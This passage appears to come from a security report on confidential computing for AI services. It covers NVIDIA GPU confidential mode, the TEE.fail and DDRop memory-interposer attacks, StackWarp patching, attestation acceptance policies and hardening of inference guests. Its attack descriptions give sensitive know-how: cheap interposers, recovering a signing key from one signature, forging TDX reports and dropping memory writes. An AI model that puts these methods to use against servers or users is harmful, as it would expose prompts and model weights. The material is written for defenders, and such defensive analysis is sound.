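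A client can detect some simple forms of relaying. It can use the random number to detect an old report, and the public key to detect a server that merely forwards another server's report. Neither check detects a connection diverted to a compromised machine that has an acceptable report. To detect that, the client would need a list of the service's chips to compare with the chip ID in the report. If the client suspects the provider itself, someone else has to keep the list. The IETF, which sets internet standards, has a working group on attested connections that now uses formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a protocol has its intended properties. That should lead to better ways of tying a report to a connection, but the client will still have to trust the processor that signed the report.

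## Checking the GPU and physical access to the server

Most AI services run the model on a GPU, which has its own keys and signs its own attestation report, so customers have to check both the GPU and the CPU. The GPU's report means little if an attacker controls the guest that operates the GPU. Researchers with physical access to an Intel server have also forged the CPU's report using cheap equipment.

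### NVIDIA's confidential mode

NVIDIA introduced its confidential mode with Hopper, the generation of GPUs that includes the H100. The mode works only with a confidential virtual machine, such as an SEV-SNP or TDX guest. On an ordinary server, the host can read the GPU's memory and change its settings over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its plug-in devices. In confidential mode, a firewall on the GPU blocks most of this access, including access to the compute protected region, which makes up most of the GPU's memory and holds the weights and prompts while the model runs. Data in this region is unencrypted because the GPU has to calculate with it.

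Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together how the GPU gets into this state from patents, the driver's source code and experiments on an H100:

1. The GPU starts, and its built-in control processors check NVIDIA's signature on each piece of firmware before running it.
2. The NVIDIA driver inside the guest agrees on a shared secret with the GPU. The two derive 44 keys from it for different kinds of traffic, such as commands, data going to the GPU and data coming back.
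3. The guest requests an attestation report, which contains hashes of the GPU's firmware and settings. The GPU signs it with a key derived from its firmware and from a secret that NVIDIA burned into the chip.
4. Software in the guest follows the certificates back to NVIDIA, asks an NVIDIA service whether any of them has been revoked, and compares the hashes with reference values that NVIDIA publishes. If everything matches, the user can let the GPU start work.

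The GPU cannot read the guest's private memory, so NVIDIA's software in the guest has to encrypt each prompt and put it in a shared page. The GPU fetches the encrypted prompt and decrypts it inside the protected region. Answers return the same way. Both sides also keep a counter that goes up with every message, so the GPU rejects an old message if the host records and resends it.

### What Hopper leaves unencrypted

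An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so a model with 400 GB of weights needs at least five of them. GPUs that share a model constantly exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. Hopper's multi-GPU confidential mode encrypts only the PCIe traffic. NVIDIA left NVLink unencrypted for speed, according to Gu and colleagues. Anyone who can tap these links or the switches between them can therefore read the intermediate results. The results are numbers, but an attacker who knows the model might be able to work out much of the prompt from them.

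The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts NVLink too. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the slowdown from confidential computing on a server with eight B200 GPUs and a TDX guest. Running a large model confidentially reduced throughput by about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight. Training on eight GPUs reduced it by 10 to 13%. Badly configured software reduced it by 30 to 40%, so a provider that reports a large slowdown may need to fix its settings.

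The two researchers work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, and their paper measures speed and assumes the security. They write that Blackwell also keeps data encrypted in the GPU's memory, but their list of what the mode encrypts covers only PCIe transfers, commands and NVLink. It is safer to assume that anyone who gets inside the chip's package can read GPU memory. Gu and colleagues consider getting inside difficult and likely to destroy the chip, and NVIDIA's threat model excludes such an attack.

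Customers should also ask whether the GPU's debug mode is off. Confidential mode normally disables profiling tools and precise timers so that they can't leak data, and Asad and Grunseid had to switch on debug mode for some of their measurements.

### The guest controls the GPU

NVIDIA's driver runs inside the guest, so an attacker with root access there controls the driver and all of its keys. The attacker can read prompts and weights without the keys, because both pass through the guest before the driver encrypts them. The attacker can also send their own programs to the GPU, which will run them because they arrive with valid keys and signatures. StackWarp is one way to get root access, and it doesn't rely on a flaw in the GPU.

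The GPU's attestation report would not reveal the takeover, because it describes the GPU's firmware and settings, not the guest. The software that checks this report usually runs in the guest, where the attacker can replace it. If a service tells its users only that "the GPU passed attestation", they have to trust the guest that reported it.

A compromised guest also makes attacks on the GPU more practical. Researchers have found cache side channels and ways to inject code on NVIDIA GPUs, but these usually require direct access to the GPU, which the host does not have in confidential mode. Gu and colleagues warn that these attacks become critical once an attacker has broken into the guest. Against a malicious host, an older H100 with a fully patched CPU is therefore a better choice than a new B200 with an unpatched one.

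### What outsiders have been able to check

Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by trying to read about 4.2 million positions in the GPU's control registers from the host. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of them returned nonzero values that were not errors. With it on, only 1,042 positions, or 0.02%, still did. The firewall works, but NVIDIA has not published what those 1,042 positions contain, and the researchers want it to explain why the host needs them.

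They then examined six kinds of traffic between the guest and the GPU:

| Traffic | What they found on an H100 |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's control processor | The contents are encrypted, but the host can read and change the queue information, and might reorder, repeat or drop commands |
| Memory transfers through the control processor | Encrypted, though timing can hint at their size |
| Reports of memory errors | Encrypted, but the host can see when one occurs |
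| Management of memory shared by processor and GPU | Mostly encrypted; some control data in the setup channel is exposed |
| Orders to erase GPU memory | Signed but readable, and the host can tamper with the signal that the job is finished |
| Prompts, weights and GPU programs | Unknown, because NVIDIA's software for this traffic is closed |

The researchers did not recover any prompts or model weights through these gaps, but the host could use the gaps to learn what kind of work the GPU is doing, and perhaps to disrupt it. A false signal that a memory erasure has finished could be more serious, because the driver might then reuse memory that still holds someone's data, though the researchers did not demonstrate this.

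The last row matters most to an AI service. The researchers could see which keys CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on the GPU, requested from the driver, but not how CUDA used them. Their account of how prompts and weights are protected is therefore an educated guess. They had trouble establishing even basic facts, such as which of the GPU's control processors performs attestation, because an NVIDIA talk names one and NVIDIA's patents name another.

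Researchers have published far more attacks on SEV-SNP than on NVIDIA's confidential mode. One reason may be that AMD's firmware is partly open and NVIDIA's is not, so the shorter list for NVIDIA is weak evidence that its design is safer. NVIDIA could make its design easier to assess by publishing specifications, or by letting outside reviewers examine the closed software and publish their findings.

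### TEE.fail

In October 2025, researchers mainly from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on DDR5, the type of memory in current servers. It uses an interposer between the processor and a memory module to record encrypted traffic. Earlier work had estimated the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a version built for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. As the test-equipment maker Keysight (2025) explains, two attacks published shortly before TEE.fail worked on the older DDR4 memory, with WireTap recording ciphertext and Battering RAM making two addresses share the same memory cells.

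The attacker also has to control the host's software. The interposer can monitor only one of the server's memory channels, so the researchers changed the operating system to place the data they wanted on that channel. They emptied the caches to force the data out to memory and used page faults to pause the victim at the right moments. They could then compare ciphertexts because the memory encryption is deterministic.

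Their main target was a small Intel enclave whose key vouches for the keys that sign SGX and TDX reports. For each signature, the enclave creates a new secret number k and processes it a few bits at a time. Each group of bits selects an entry from a small table. With groups of four bits, for example, the table has 16 entries. The team recorded how the entries looked in encrypted form and then recognised which ones the enclave used, which revealed k. The private key d follows from a formula:

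d = (s × k − h) / r mod n

Here r and s are the two parts of the signature, h is a hash of the signed message, and n is a public constant. If n = 13, h = 6, r = 3, s = 2 and k = 4, then s × k − h is 2, so 3 × d must leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 13. This gives d = 5, since 3 × 5 = 15. Real keys are far longer, but the calculation works the same way, so observing a single signature is enough to find d.

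The server was fully patched, and Intel's system listed it as "UpToDate". With the server's key, the researchers could sign a report for any software, including software running outside any enclave. They tried this on dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running applications in TDX guests. One of the applications was a front end for a language model. The researchers presented a forged TDX report together with a genuine NVIDIA report from a GPU in a different computer. Both reports passed, although the work ran without any protection. Because the TDX report was forged, the user had no reliable evidence that the GPU belonged to the server they had reached.

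On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the team extracted signing keys from OpenSSL inside an SEV-SNP guest. The attack worked even though ciphertext hiding was switched on and OpenSSL's signing code was written, as AMD advises, so that its timing does not depend on secrets. The team does not report stealing the key that AMD's secure processor uses to sign attestation reports, so the result is less damaging for AMD than for Intel.

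### Freshness and DDRop

TEE.fail only observes memory traffic, but DDRop, which a team from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google disclosed in September 2026, changes what is in memory by dropping writes.

It works because server memory encryption does not guarantee freshness, the property that a program reading an address gets the latest value written there. Suppose a guest stores "access allowed" for an employee and later replaces it with "access denied". If the second write never reaches the memory chips, they still hold the ciphertext of "access allowed", which decrypts correctly because the key and the address have not changed. TDX's check values do not protect against such replays.

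To detect the missing write, the processor would need a record of every block's latest version, kept where an attacker cannot change it. A terabyte of memory contains about 17 billion cache lines, too many to track inside the chip. The original SGX arranged its version counters in a tree and kept only the top on the chip, but every memory access then required extra checks. Chuang and colleagues note that Intel dropped this protection when it expanded SGX's encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. The link between a guest and an NVIDIA GPU does have freshness, because counting messages is much easier than tracking every block of memory.

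*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an interposer board whose parts cost $159. The board causes an error in a write command and blocks the signal that would report it, so the memory module discards the command and the processor continues as if the write had succeeded. It runs at the memory's full speed, whereas TEE.fail had to slow the memory down, which an operator might notice. An attacker who already controls the host needs only a few minutes at the server to install the board and can do the rest from software. The team has published the designs.

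#### How DDRop breaks TDX

On TDX, the page tables that decide which memory a guest can reach are in encrypted main memory, and only Intel's TDX module may change them. When the module sets up a new page table, it first fills it with empty entries. DDRop drops these writes, so the table keeps whatever the attacker left there earlier. The attacker's own guest can then map any physical address in the server, including the data that the TDX module keeps about other guests. The team used this in two ways:

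- **Reading another guest.** The attacker overwrites the victim's settings. The victim's data has a different encryption key, so, as in Fabricked, the host can only write noise and try again until the bit that permits debugging is set. It then copies the victim's memory in readable form and puts the original settings back.
- **Forging a report.** The attacker starts a malicious guest and replaces its launch measurement with that of trusted software. The measurement has the same key as the attacker's guest, so the attacker can write the exact value. Intel's software then signs a valid report for the wrong program.

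TDX has two integrity modes. The optional one, cryptographic integrity, uses the 28-bit check values that Intel promotes. It would stop the first attack, because the check value would not match data written with another guest's key. It does not stop the second, because a user's phone that accepts a forged report will send its prompts to the attacker's guest in either mode. Customers should still ask for cryptographic integrity.

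#### Why AMD comes off better

SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes a more limited effect on SEV-SNP. De Meulemeester and colleagues likewise describe interference with protected guests on both platforms but forged reports only on TDX.

A likely reason is that SEV-SNP has no trusted page tables of this kind to corrupt. AMD leaves the nested page tables to the hypervisor, assumes they may be wrong, and checks each access against the reverse map table. TDX relies on the contents of the page tables for protection, so a few lost writes can give an attacker access to the whole memory.

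This should not reassure AMD's customers much. A guest that continues with old data can make the same kinds of mistakes as under CacheWarp, an attack that recovered an RSA key from an SEV-SNP guest. AMD's patch for CacheWarp would not stop an interposer. The reverse map table is also in main memory, and Fabricked showed that an attacker can gain a lot by interfering with it.

### Testing the makers' reply

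AMD says in its response to TEE.fail, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), that it plans no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel gave the same answer, and both companies repeated it for DDRop. They could do little for existing servers anyway. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update cannot change how its processors encrypt memory.

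AMD sometimes fixes flaws outside its threat model. In December 2025 it released updates for one that let an attacker with physical access run code on the secure processor. The flaw was in firmware, which AMD can replace. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* calls the updates a defence-in-depth measure.

The makers' reply assumes that someone trustworthy guards the server. How well it holds up depends on who the attacker is.

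#### A cloud operator's employee

DDRop requires both physical access to the server and control of its hypervisor. A large data centre may split these between a technician who replaces memory modules and an administrator who may never enter the building, so two employees would probably have to work together. In a small data centre, one person might have both. Someone could also install an interposer by tampering with the server during delivery.

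A provider can make physical tampering harder with locked racks, cameras, a rule that nobody works on a server alone, and inspections of memory modules on delivery and after repairs. If the provider shows that it does these things, customers who trust the company but worry about a rogue employee can reasonably accept the makers' reply. The reply is not enough for customers who distrust the company itself, as WhatsApp users may distrust Meta, because the people who carry out these measures work for the company.

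#### A seized server

If police or an intelligence agency switch off a server and take it away, they will find little in its memory. Each guest's encryption key is random and is lost when the power goes off, and both AMD and Intel promise protection in this case. The disks may still hold encrypted weights.

An order that makes the provider cooperate is more dangerous than a raid. De Meulemeester and colleagues list access compelled by law enforcement as one way to install an interposer. If an agency makes the provider install one and keep the server running, the agency can read prompts as users send them, and the users will see nothing unusual.

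A seized Intel server can also cause harm later, because whoever has it can switch it on in a laboratory and extract its attestation key, as TEE.fail did. This key doesn't decrypt old prompts, because guests generate new connection keys when they start. But it can sign a false report that causes a key server to release the key to the weights. A developer that learns of a seizure should immediately set its key server to reject that machine.

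#### An owner under audit

The reply does not help here, because the owner also controls the building and can practise on as many machines as it likes. TEE.fail showed that equipment for extracting an Intel attestation key can cost less than $1,000.

Inspecting the server during the audit would not be enough, because a key stolen with an interposer still works after the owner removes the device. The inspectors would need to know that nobody had tampered with the chip since it left the factory, and then keep it under seal or constant watch. Otherwise they should treat a report from the owner's hardware as a statement by the owner, and look for other evidence.

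### One stolen key and other people's servers

Reading a server's memory affects only the people who use that server, but a stolen Intel attestation key can be used anywhere, as can the root seed of a Milan processor. A verifier that accepts any genuine, fully patched chip will also accept a fake server's report signed with the stolen key, although the attacker still has to divert the victim's connection to the fake server.

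The risk grows with the number of chips that a verifier accepts. If each of N chips has lost its key with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one has is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each of 10,000 chips independently has a one-in-10,000 chance of being broken, the chance that at least one is broken is about 63%. The risk is higher for a verifier that accepts any genuine chip, because it also accepts chips that attackers bought in order to break.

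Some blockchain services let anyone join with their own server if it passes attestation. Chuang and colleagues attacked one such service, Secret Network, which runs private contracts in SGX enclaves. All of its main servers share one master key. The researchers extracted a private key from the enclave on a single machine and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the confidential data of the whole network. They did not need to forge an attestation report. An AI company that gives every inference server the same key to its weights has the same weakness, because an attacker who gets the key from the least protected server can decrypt the model that all of them run.

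## Patching the host and deciding which machines to accept

One unpatched host can expose a key that all of a service's servers share, so the operator has to patch every host. Customers can't inspect the hosts, so they have to decide from the attestation report which machines to accept.

For StackWarp, the operator should install AMD's microcode, or switch off simultaneous multithreading (SMT), which the attack needs, until the microcode is in place.

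### How a patch can stop StackWarp

StackWarp relies on the control bit for the stack engine and on the offset that the core holds back while the engine is off. Zhang and colleagues propose three repairs:

- **Block the control bit.** The processor refuses to let software change the bit, so the host can't switch the engine off.
- **Clear the offset.** The core discards any offset it is holding back whenever it switches from one program to another. The host can still switch the engine off, but an offset prepared in the host's own code no longer reaches the guest.
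- **Add a lock.** The boot firmware sets the bit and locks it, and the processor starts SEV-SNP guests only if the lock is on.

The researchers expect none of these repairs to slow the processor. AMD never documented the bit, so ordinary software shouldn't depend on it either.

Locking the bit looks safer than clearing the offset. Even if the offset is cleared, the host might be able to switch the engine off while the guest is in the middle of stack instructions. The team discovered the flaw by flipping the bit while a guest was running. A lock would also let operators keep the engine off permanently, which would close the side channel that researchers at ETH Zurich found in it.

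AMD doesn't describe its fix, but it attributes the flaw to inadequate access controls on the bit. This suggests that the new microcode blocks changes to that bit.

### Patching a host

AMD released the fix as standalone microcode, which a server can load while running, and as new platform firmware, which server makers build into their BIOS updates. A BIOS update requires a restart, so the guests have to move to another server or stop.

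Standalone microcode may not load on a server with an old BIOS, because newer microcode depends on AMD's fix for an earlier flaw called EntrySign, and that fix requires a BIOS update. AMD's processors are supposed to accept only microcode that AMD has signed. EntrySign let an administrator load malicious microcode, which could break the confidentiality and integrity of an SEV-SNP guest.

According to Holschuh (2025), who maintains the microcode package for Debian Linux, the package contains two sets of microcode for Zen 3 and Zen 4 servers, and the newest set works only with an updated BIOS. A server with an old BIOS gets the older set and remains vulnerable to EntrySign and to everything AMD has fixed in microcode since. An operator can therefore install the right package and still leave the host vulnerable to StackWarp.

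The following order avoids this problem:

1. List every SEV-SNP host with its exact processor variant, BIOS version, microcode version and SMT setting.
2. Install a BIOS that fixes EntrySign, and restart the host.
3. Update the host's operating system, because its microcode driver has to recognise which set of microcode the server can load.
4. Load the microcode that fixes StackWarp.
5. Start a test guest, request an attestation report, and compare its microcode version with AMD's minimum. A message that the package installed successfully doesn't prove that the processor loaded the patch.

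If the server maker offers no BIOS with the EntrySign fix, the operator should stop running confidential virtual machines on that server. Turning off SMT would block StackWarp, but an intruder could still load malicious microcode.

Switching SMT off is more useful when AMD has not yet released a patch or the operator needs time to test one. Zhang advised operators to check whether SMT is on and to consider switching it off temporarily for guests with high integrity requirements, according to The Hacker News. Switching it off in the BIOS settings is safer than doing so only in the host's operating system, because an intruder who controls the host may be able to reverse the operating system's setting.

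### What running without SMT costs

With SMT off, a server with 64 cores runs 64 threads at once instead of 128. It loses less than half its computing power, because the two threads on each core were sharing its resources. If a core does s times as much work with two threads as with one, switching SMT off reduces the server's maximum throughput by

1 − 1/s

If s is 1.25, for example, the loss is 1 − 1/1.25 = 20%. The value of s tends to be high for programs that often wait for memory and low for programs that keep the arithmetic units busy.

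Zhang and colleagues recommend switching SMT off but don't say how much performance is lost, and there seem to be no published measurements for confidential AI servers. For a service that runs its model on GPUs, the slowdown may be small. Suppose a request takes 1 second on the GPU and 50 milliseconds on the processor. If the processor's part takes 25% longer without SMT, the request takes 12.5 milliseconds longer, or about 1.2%. The loss could be much greater on a server whose processor is already fully occupied, or for a cloud provider that sells its capacity by the thread. Operators should test their own service at its busiest, with SMT on and off.

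AMD also has a feature called SMT protection, in which the processor forces the neighbouring thread to stay idle while an SEV-SNP guest is running, so customers don't have to rely on the host's promise to leave it idle. The host enables the feature before it starts the guest, and customers can check the attestation report to see whether it is on. Other guests can still use both threads of their cores, which makes the feature attractive for servers with a mixture of customers.

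SMT protection should in principle stop StackWarp, but Zhang and colleagues couldn't test it because AMD had not yet added support to KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. Before relying on SMT protection instead of the microcode, operators who use KVM should confirm that their version supports it and check a test guest's report.

### How long customers were exposed to StackWarp

The dates in AMD's bulletin and in the researchers' paper show who could have done something about StackWarp, and when:

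| Date | Event | Days since the report to AMD |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March 2025 | Zhang and colleagues report the flaw | 0 |
| 30 June 2025 | AMD releases platform firmware for Zen 5 servers | 98 |
| 14 July 2025 | AMD releases standalone microcode for Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 servers | 112 |
| 4 September 2025 | AMD releases platform firmware for Zen 3 servers | 164 |
| 15 December 2025 | AMD releases platform firmware for Zen 4 servers | 266 |
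| 15 January 2026 | AMD and the researchers publish the flaw | 297 |
| 27 February 2026 | AMD adds the minimum versions for attestation to its bulletin | 340 |

For the first 98 days, no patch was available for any server. After AMD released the microcode, another 185 days passed before customers learned that they needed it. They then waited 43 more days for AMD to publish the version numbers to look for in a report.

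The delay before publication gave operators time to patch before outsiders knew about the flaw, but it did not help customers who distrust the operator.

Customers could have avoided much of this exposure with a general rule that hosts must install new microcode and firmware within 60 days of AMD's release. From 12 September 2025, 125 days before the flaw became public, they would have rejected machines without the microcode that fixes StackWarp. They could have applied the rule without knowing about StackWarp, but they would have needed to know that AMD had released new microcode, so their contract should require the provider to tell them.

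Operators who rely on a Linux distribution for microcode may have waited much longer. Debian added the fixed package to its unstable version on 6 December 2025, with a warning from Holschuh that it could cause problems on older releases. According to Zaiden's *amd64-microcode* notice (2026), Ubuntu 24.04 received the same version on 25 June 2026, 161 days after publication. Debian's security tracker still listed both stable Debian releases as vulnerable on 21 November 2026.

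EntrySign was the main reason for the delay. In Debian's *Bug#1109035* (2026), Holschuh explains that the new package would leave servers with an old BIOS worse off unless their Linux kernel was also changed. Large cloud providers can get microcode directly from AMD, so the delay matters more for companies that run their own servers.

AMD lists its first- and second-generation EPYC processors as "not affected" only because they lack SEV-SNP, so the listing is not a reason for customers to accept them.

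### Skyfall and Mior

AMD's microcode fix for Skyfall and its secure processor firmware fix for Mior are both dated 12 August 2026. The Hacker News reported both attacks 93 days later, on 13 November. AMD planned to give server makers the platform firmware for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December, so the platform firmware for Mior was due 18 to 48 days after that report.

As of 5 December 2026, there was no clear public confirmation that either platform update had shipped. Even when AMD delivers on time, server makers have to build and test a BIOS for each model. Operators should ask their server maker for the date of the BIOS update, and customers should treat a host as unpatched until its attestation report shows that it has been patched.

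The 60-day rule would have required the August microcode and firmware by 11 October, 33 days before the report. A 90-day rule would have left a margin of only three days. But an operator that could install the Mior fix only through a BIOS update could not have met either deadline. Its customers would then have had to accept a vulnerable host or go without the service.

Customers also need general rules because few of them can study each flaw. In November 2026, Intel and AMD published more than 50 new advisories covering over 200 vulnerabilities, including critical flaws in Intel's TDX software (Kovacs, 2026, *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*). Some fixes were still pending or unavailable. Customers can require current versions and investigate the exceptions.

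### An example acceptance policy

An acceptance policy is a set of rules that the customer's verifier applies to every attestation report before it sends any secrets. Minimum versions need the most care because AMD numbers microcode separately for each processor variant. The microcode values below come from AMD's StackWarp bulletin. The firmware values come from AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, which covers Fabricked, the attack that misroutes the secure processor's writes. All values are hexadecimal.

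| Processor series | Variant | Minimum microcode, for StackWarp | Minimum SEV-SNP firmware, for Fabricked |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7003 (Zen 3) | Milan | DE | 1D |
| EPYC 7003 (Zen 3) | Milan-X | 47 | 1D |
| EPYC 8004 (Zen 4) | Siena | None given | 1C |
| EPYC 9004 (Zen 4) | Genoa | 56 | 1C |
| EPYC 9004 (Zen 4) | Genoa-X | 51 | 1C |
| EPYC 9004 (Zen 4) | Bergamo | 1B | 1C |
| EPYC 9005 (Zen 5) | Turin | 51 | 5 |
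| EPYC 9005 (Zen 5) | Turin Dense | 4E | 5 |

These minimum values cover flaws that became public by early 2026. Skyfall and Mior require newer versions, so customers should take their minimums from AMD's latest bulletins.

Version numbers don't show every fix. For a flaw that let an attacker with physical access run code on the secure processor, AMD tells customers to look for a separate flag in the report's platform information. For Fabricked on Milan, they have to check both a flag and the version. AMD (2026) lists the version numbers and flags in its May bulletin on EPYC processors. Asad and colleagues describe another useful entry showing that the server checked at startup whether two memory addresses led to the same place.

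The following policy would suit a key server that protects a model's weights:

| Rule | Setting | What it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum versions and flags | AMD's latest values for the exact variant, within 60 days of release | StackWarp, Skyfall, Fabricked, Mior and other flaws that AMD has fixed |
| SMT | Guest policy forbids it | StackWarp on an unpatched host; spying from another thread on the same core |
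| Debugging | Off | A host that reads the guest through the secure processor's debug commands |
| Ciphertext hiding | On | HyperTheft, CipherSteal and other software attacks that compare ciphertext |
| Chip | On a list of expected chips, with no Milan processors | Reports signed with a key stolen from another machine; the software-only extraction of Milan's root seed |
| Age of report | New random number each time; new report every hour | Replayed reports; machines accepted under an older policy |

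A service that is short of processor capacity could allow SMT once the attestation report shows the StackWarp microcode fix, because SMT is then no longer a known way to move the guest's stack pointer. A key server releases its key rarely and to few machines, so it can keep requiring SMT to be off.

The verifier should check the versions first. On a host with vulnerable firmware, Fabricked or Mior can turn debugging on after launch, so the debugging rule gives no protection.

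Asad and colleagues write that a guest can require ciphertext hiding, but AMD lists it as a Zen 5 feature, so requiring it may mean giving up Zen 4 servers. The requirement is worthwhile for a guest that holds valuable keys or processes images on the CPU. A service that can't get Zen 5 servers could accept Zen 4 as a temporary exception if its software avoids writing repeated secret values to memory.

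The age limit determines how quickly a stricter policy takes effect. Suppose AMD discloses a new flaw and the customer raises the minimum version at one o'clock. If connections can go a week without a new check, clients may keep sending prompts to a vulnerable guest for that long. With an hourly check, they stop by two o'clock. The verifier can itself measure the age, starting when it sends the random number.

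### Attacks that pass every rule

A host can satisfy the whole policy and still attack the guest in several ways:

- **Watching memory accesses.** The host can still follow a tokenizer or a model that skips neurons, or single-step the guest. AMD considers such side channels out of scope, so there is no patched version for a verifier to require.
- **Attaching equipment to the memory.** The interposers used in TEE.fail and DDRop would both pass, and AMD plans no fix for the first.
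- **Using a flaw that has no fix yet.** StackWarp would have passed any version rule for its first 98 days. Only a rule against SMT would have stopped it.
- **Attacking the guest's software.** An approved program may still have a security hole or log prompts.
- **Forging reports from a listed chip.** An operator that has extracted the signing secret of its own chip will pass, because that chip is on the list.

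Customers who worry about these attacks need protection that the attestation report can't provide, such as a tokenizer that hides its memory accesses or guards who don't work for the operator.

### What goes wrong with patches and policies

#### Server makers deliver patches late

Operators may receive a fix months after AMD releases it, because the BIOS goes from AMD to the motherboard maker, then often to a seller, and finally to the operator. AMD had released its firmware against Fabricked by mid-December 2025, but in April 2026 the server seller Thomas-Krenn still could not offer some of the BIOS versions its customers needed, according to its advisory *AMD Security Vulnerabilities* (2026).

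Operators can reduce this delay by asking, when they buy servers, for a contract that sets a deadline for security updates. They can also keep some patched servers in reserve to move confidential guests off a server model whose maker is slow to release updates.

#### Old versions stay acceptable

A verifier accepts whatever its policy allows, even if the policy is years out of date. The Genoa server on which Zhang and colleagues attacked OpenSSH ran microcode version 48. A customer who set 48 as the minimum in early 2025 and never raised it would still accept a server running that version, although AMD's patched version is 56.

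Patching the server once isn't enough, because a malicious host may be able to return to older firmware. Debian's entry for *CVE-2025-52536* describes a flaw that lets a privileged attacker downgrade the SEV firmware. If the policy still accepts the old version, the attacker can downgrade the host, exploit an old flaw and pass the check. Even a recent minimum version can be too low. A verifier that requires only AMD's 2025 fixes for the Transient Scheduler Attacks will accept a host that is vulnerable to the attack in *SKYFALL*.

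#### Customers reject healthy machines

Customers can also set the minimum microcode version too high, or apply it to the wrong processor. AMD's minimum is 1B for Bergamo servers and 51 for Turin servers. If a customer requires 51 everywhere, the verifier rejects patched Bergamo servers running 1B. If the customer then lowers the requirement to 1B, the verifier accepts unpatched Turin servers. The chip list should therefore record each processor's exact variant.

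The list of accepted chip IDs can cause outages. When a technician replaces a broken processor, the server gets a new chip ID, and the verifier rejects the server until someone adds the ID. Whoever adds it should first check where the chip came from, because an attacker could use a rushed approval to get a compromised chip onto the list.

The customer can also lose capacity by raising the minimum before the operator has finished patching. Suppose an operator has 1,000 servers and can patch 50 a day, so the work takes 20 days. If the customer raises the minimum on the morning of the sixth day, only 250 servers pass, and the service loses three quarters of its capacity. With a key server, the loss may be more gradual. Guests on unpatched servers keep working if they already have the key, but they can't get it again after a restart, so the customer may not connect the failures with the new policy.

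To avoid this, customers can first run the new rule without enforcing it and record which machines would fail. They can then agree with the operator on a date to start enforcing it. If an attack is already public, they should instead move the most sensitive work to the patched servers at once and accept lower capacity. An exception for a particular machine should have an expiry date, or the old version will stay accepted because nobody remembers to remove it.

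## Building the AI service so that one hardware flaw does less harm

A host can pass every version check and still have a flaw that nobody has reported. The service's builders can prepare for this through the software they run in the guest and the way they divide keys, data and work between machines.

### Turning faults into crashes

Software in the guest can't stop the host from shifting the stack pointer, but Zhang and colleagues suggest ways to make some of the resulting attacks fail. One is to use the shadow stack, a feature of newer AMD processors. When a program calls a function, the processor saves a second, protected copy of the return address. When the function returns, it compares the two copies and stops the program if they differ.

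This catches an attack that changes where a function returns to, but not one that changes other data on the stack. The researchers say which side the kernel and sudo attacks fall on. The other two rows follow from how the attacks work:

| StackWarp demonstration | What the shift changed | Effect of a shadow stack |
|---|---|---|
| Running code in the kernel | Return addresses | Stops it |
| SSH login without a password | A return address | Should stop it |
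| Root through sudo | A user number that the kernel reloads | None |
| RSA key | Mostly data in the calculation | Unreliable; stops only runs in which a return address also changed |

Builders have to turn on shadow stacks for the kernel as well as for ordinary programs, because the kernel attack used the kernel's own return addresses.

Zhang and colleagues also propose that compilers insert checks at random places in a program. Each check would measure the distance between the stack pointer and the base pointer, which marks the start of the function's data, and stop the program if the distance is too large. A similar defence has worked against faults caused by lowering the processor's voltage, but the team did not test this one. It would probably miss the sudo attack, in which the pointer was wrong for only one instruction.

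For RSA, checking each signature before releasing it is a more direct defence, and it adds only about 3% to the work of signing with a 2,048-bit key. The public exponent is usually 65,537, so verification takes 17 multiplications, while signing takes the equivalent of roughly 600.

The attacker could try to skip the check with a second shift. Programs can make that harder by accepting only one particular 64-bit number as "yes". The leftover memory address that got past OpenSSH would then count as "no", and so would a stray zero. This is an inference from how the attacks worked, and builders would need to test it.

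#### A smaller guest

An inference guest doesn't need password logins, sudo, ordinary user accounts or most background services, and leaving them out removes the starting points of the SSH, sudo and kernel attacks. Engineers then can't log in to investigate a problem, so they have to rely on logs that contain no prompts and fix faults by building a new image.

AI agents can undo this precaution. If an agent runs code that a user supplied or the model wrote, an outsider can use that code to attack from inside the guest, as someone with an account could. That code belongs in a separate guest that holds no model weights and no other users' data.

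### Hiding which memory the software reads

Shadow stacks and signature checks do nothing against a host that only watches. The usual defence is constant-time code, which performs the same steps and reads the same addresses whatever the secret is. Suppose a program must choose between the numbers a and b according to a secret bit s. Ordinary code reads one or the other. Constant-time code reads both and calculates

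result = s × a + (1 − s) × b

If a is 7 and b is 4, the result is 7 when s is 1 and 4 when s is 0, but the host sees the same accesses either way.

A program can protect a small table in a similar way, by reading every entry and keeping the one it needs. This is too slow for a tokenizer. According to Lee and colleagues, Llama 3.1's tables hold 128,000 tokens and 280,147 merging rules, and the tokenizer makes about 15.5 lookups per token. Reading both tables in full for each lookup would take more than 6 million reads per token.

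#### Oblivious lookup

Oblivious RAM gives the same protection with far fewer reads. In the version that suits tokenizers best, the program shuffles the table into a secret order and keeps entries it has already used in a small store called the stash. For each lookup, it reads the whole stash and then exactly one position in the shuffled table.

Suppose a prompt contains the word "the" twice. The first time, the program finds the entry at, say, position 83,011 and copies it to the stash. The second time, it finds the entry in the stash and reads a dummy position that it hasn't used before. The host sees reads at two unrelated positions and can't tell that the word was repeated. Once the stash is full, the program has to shuffle the table again.

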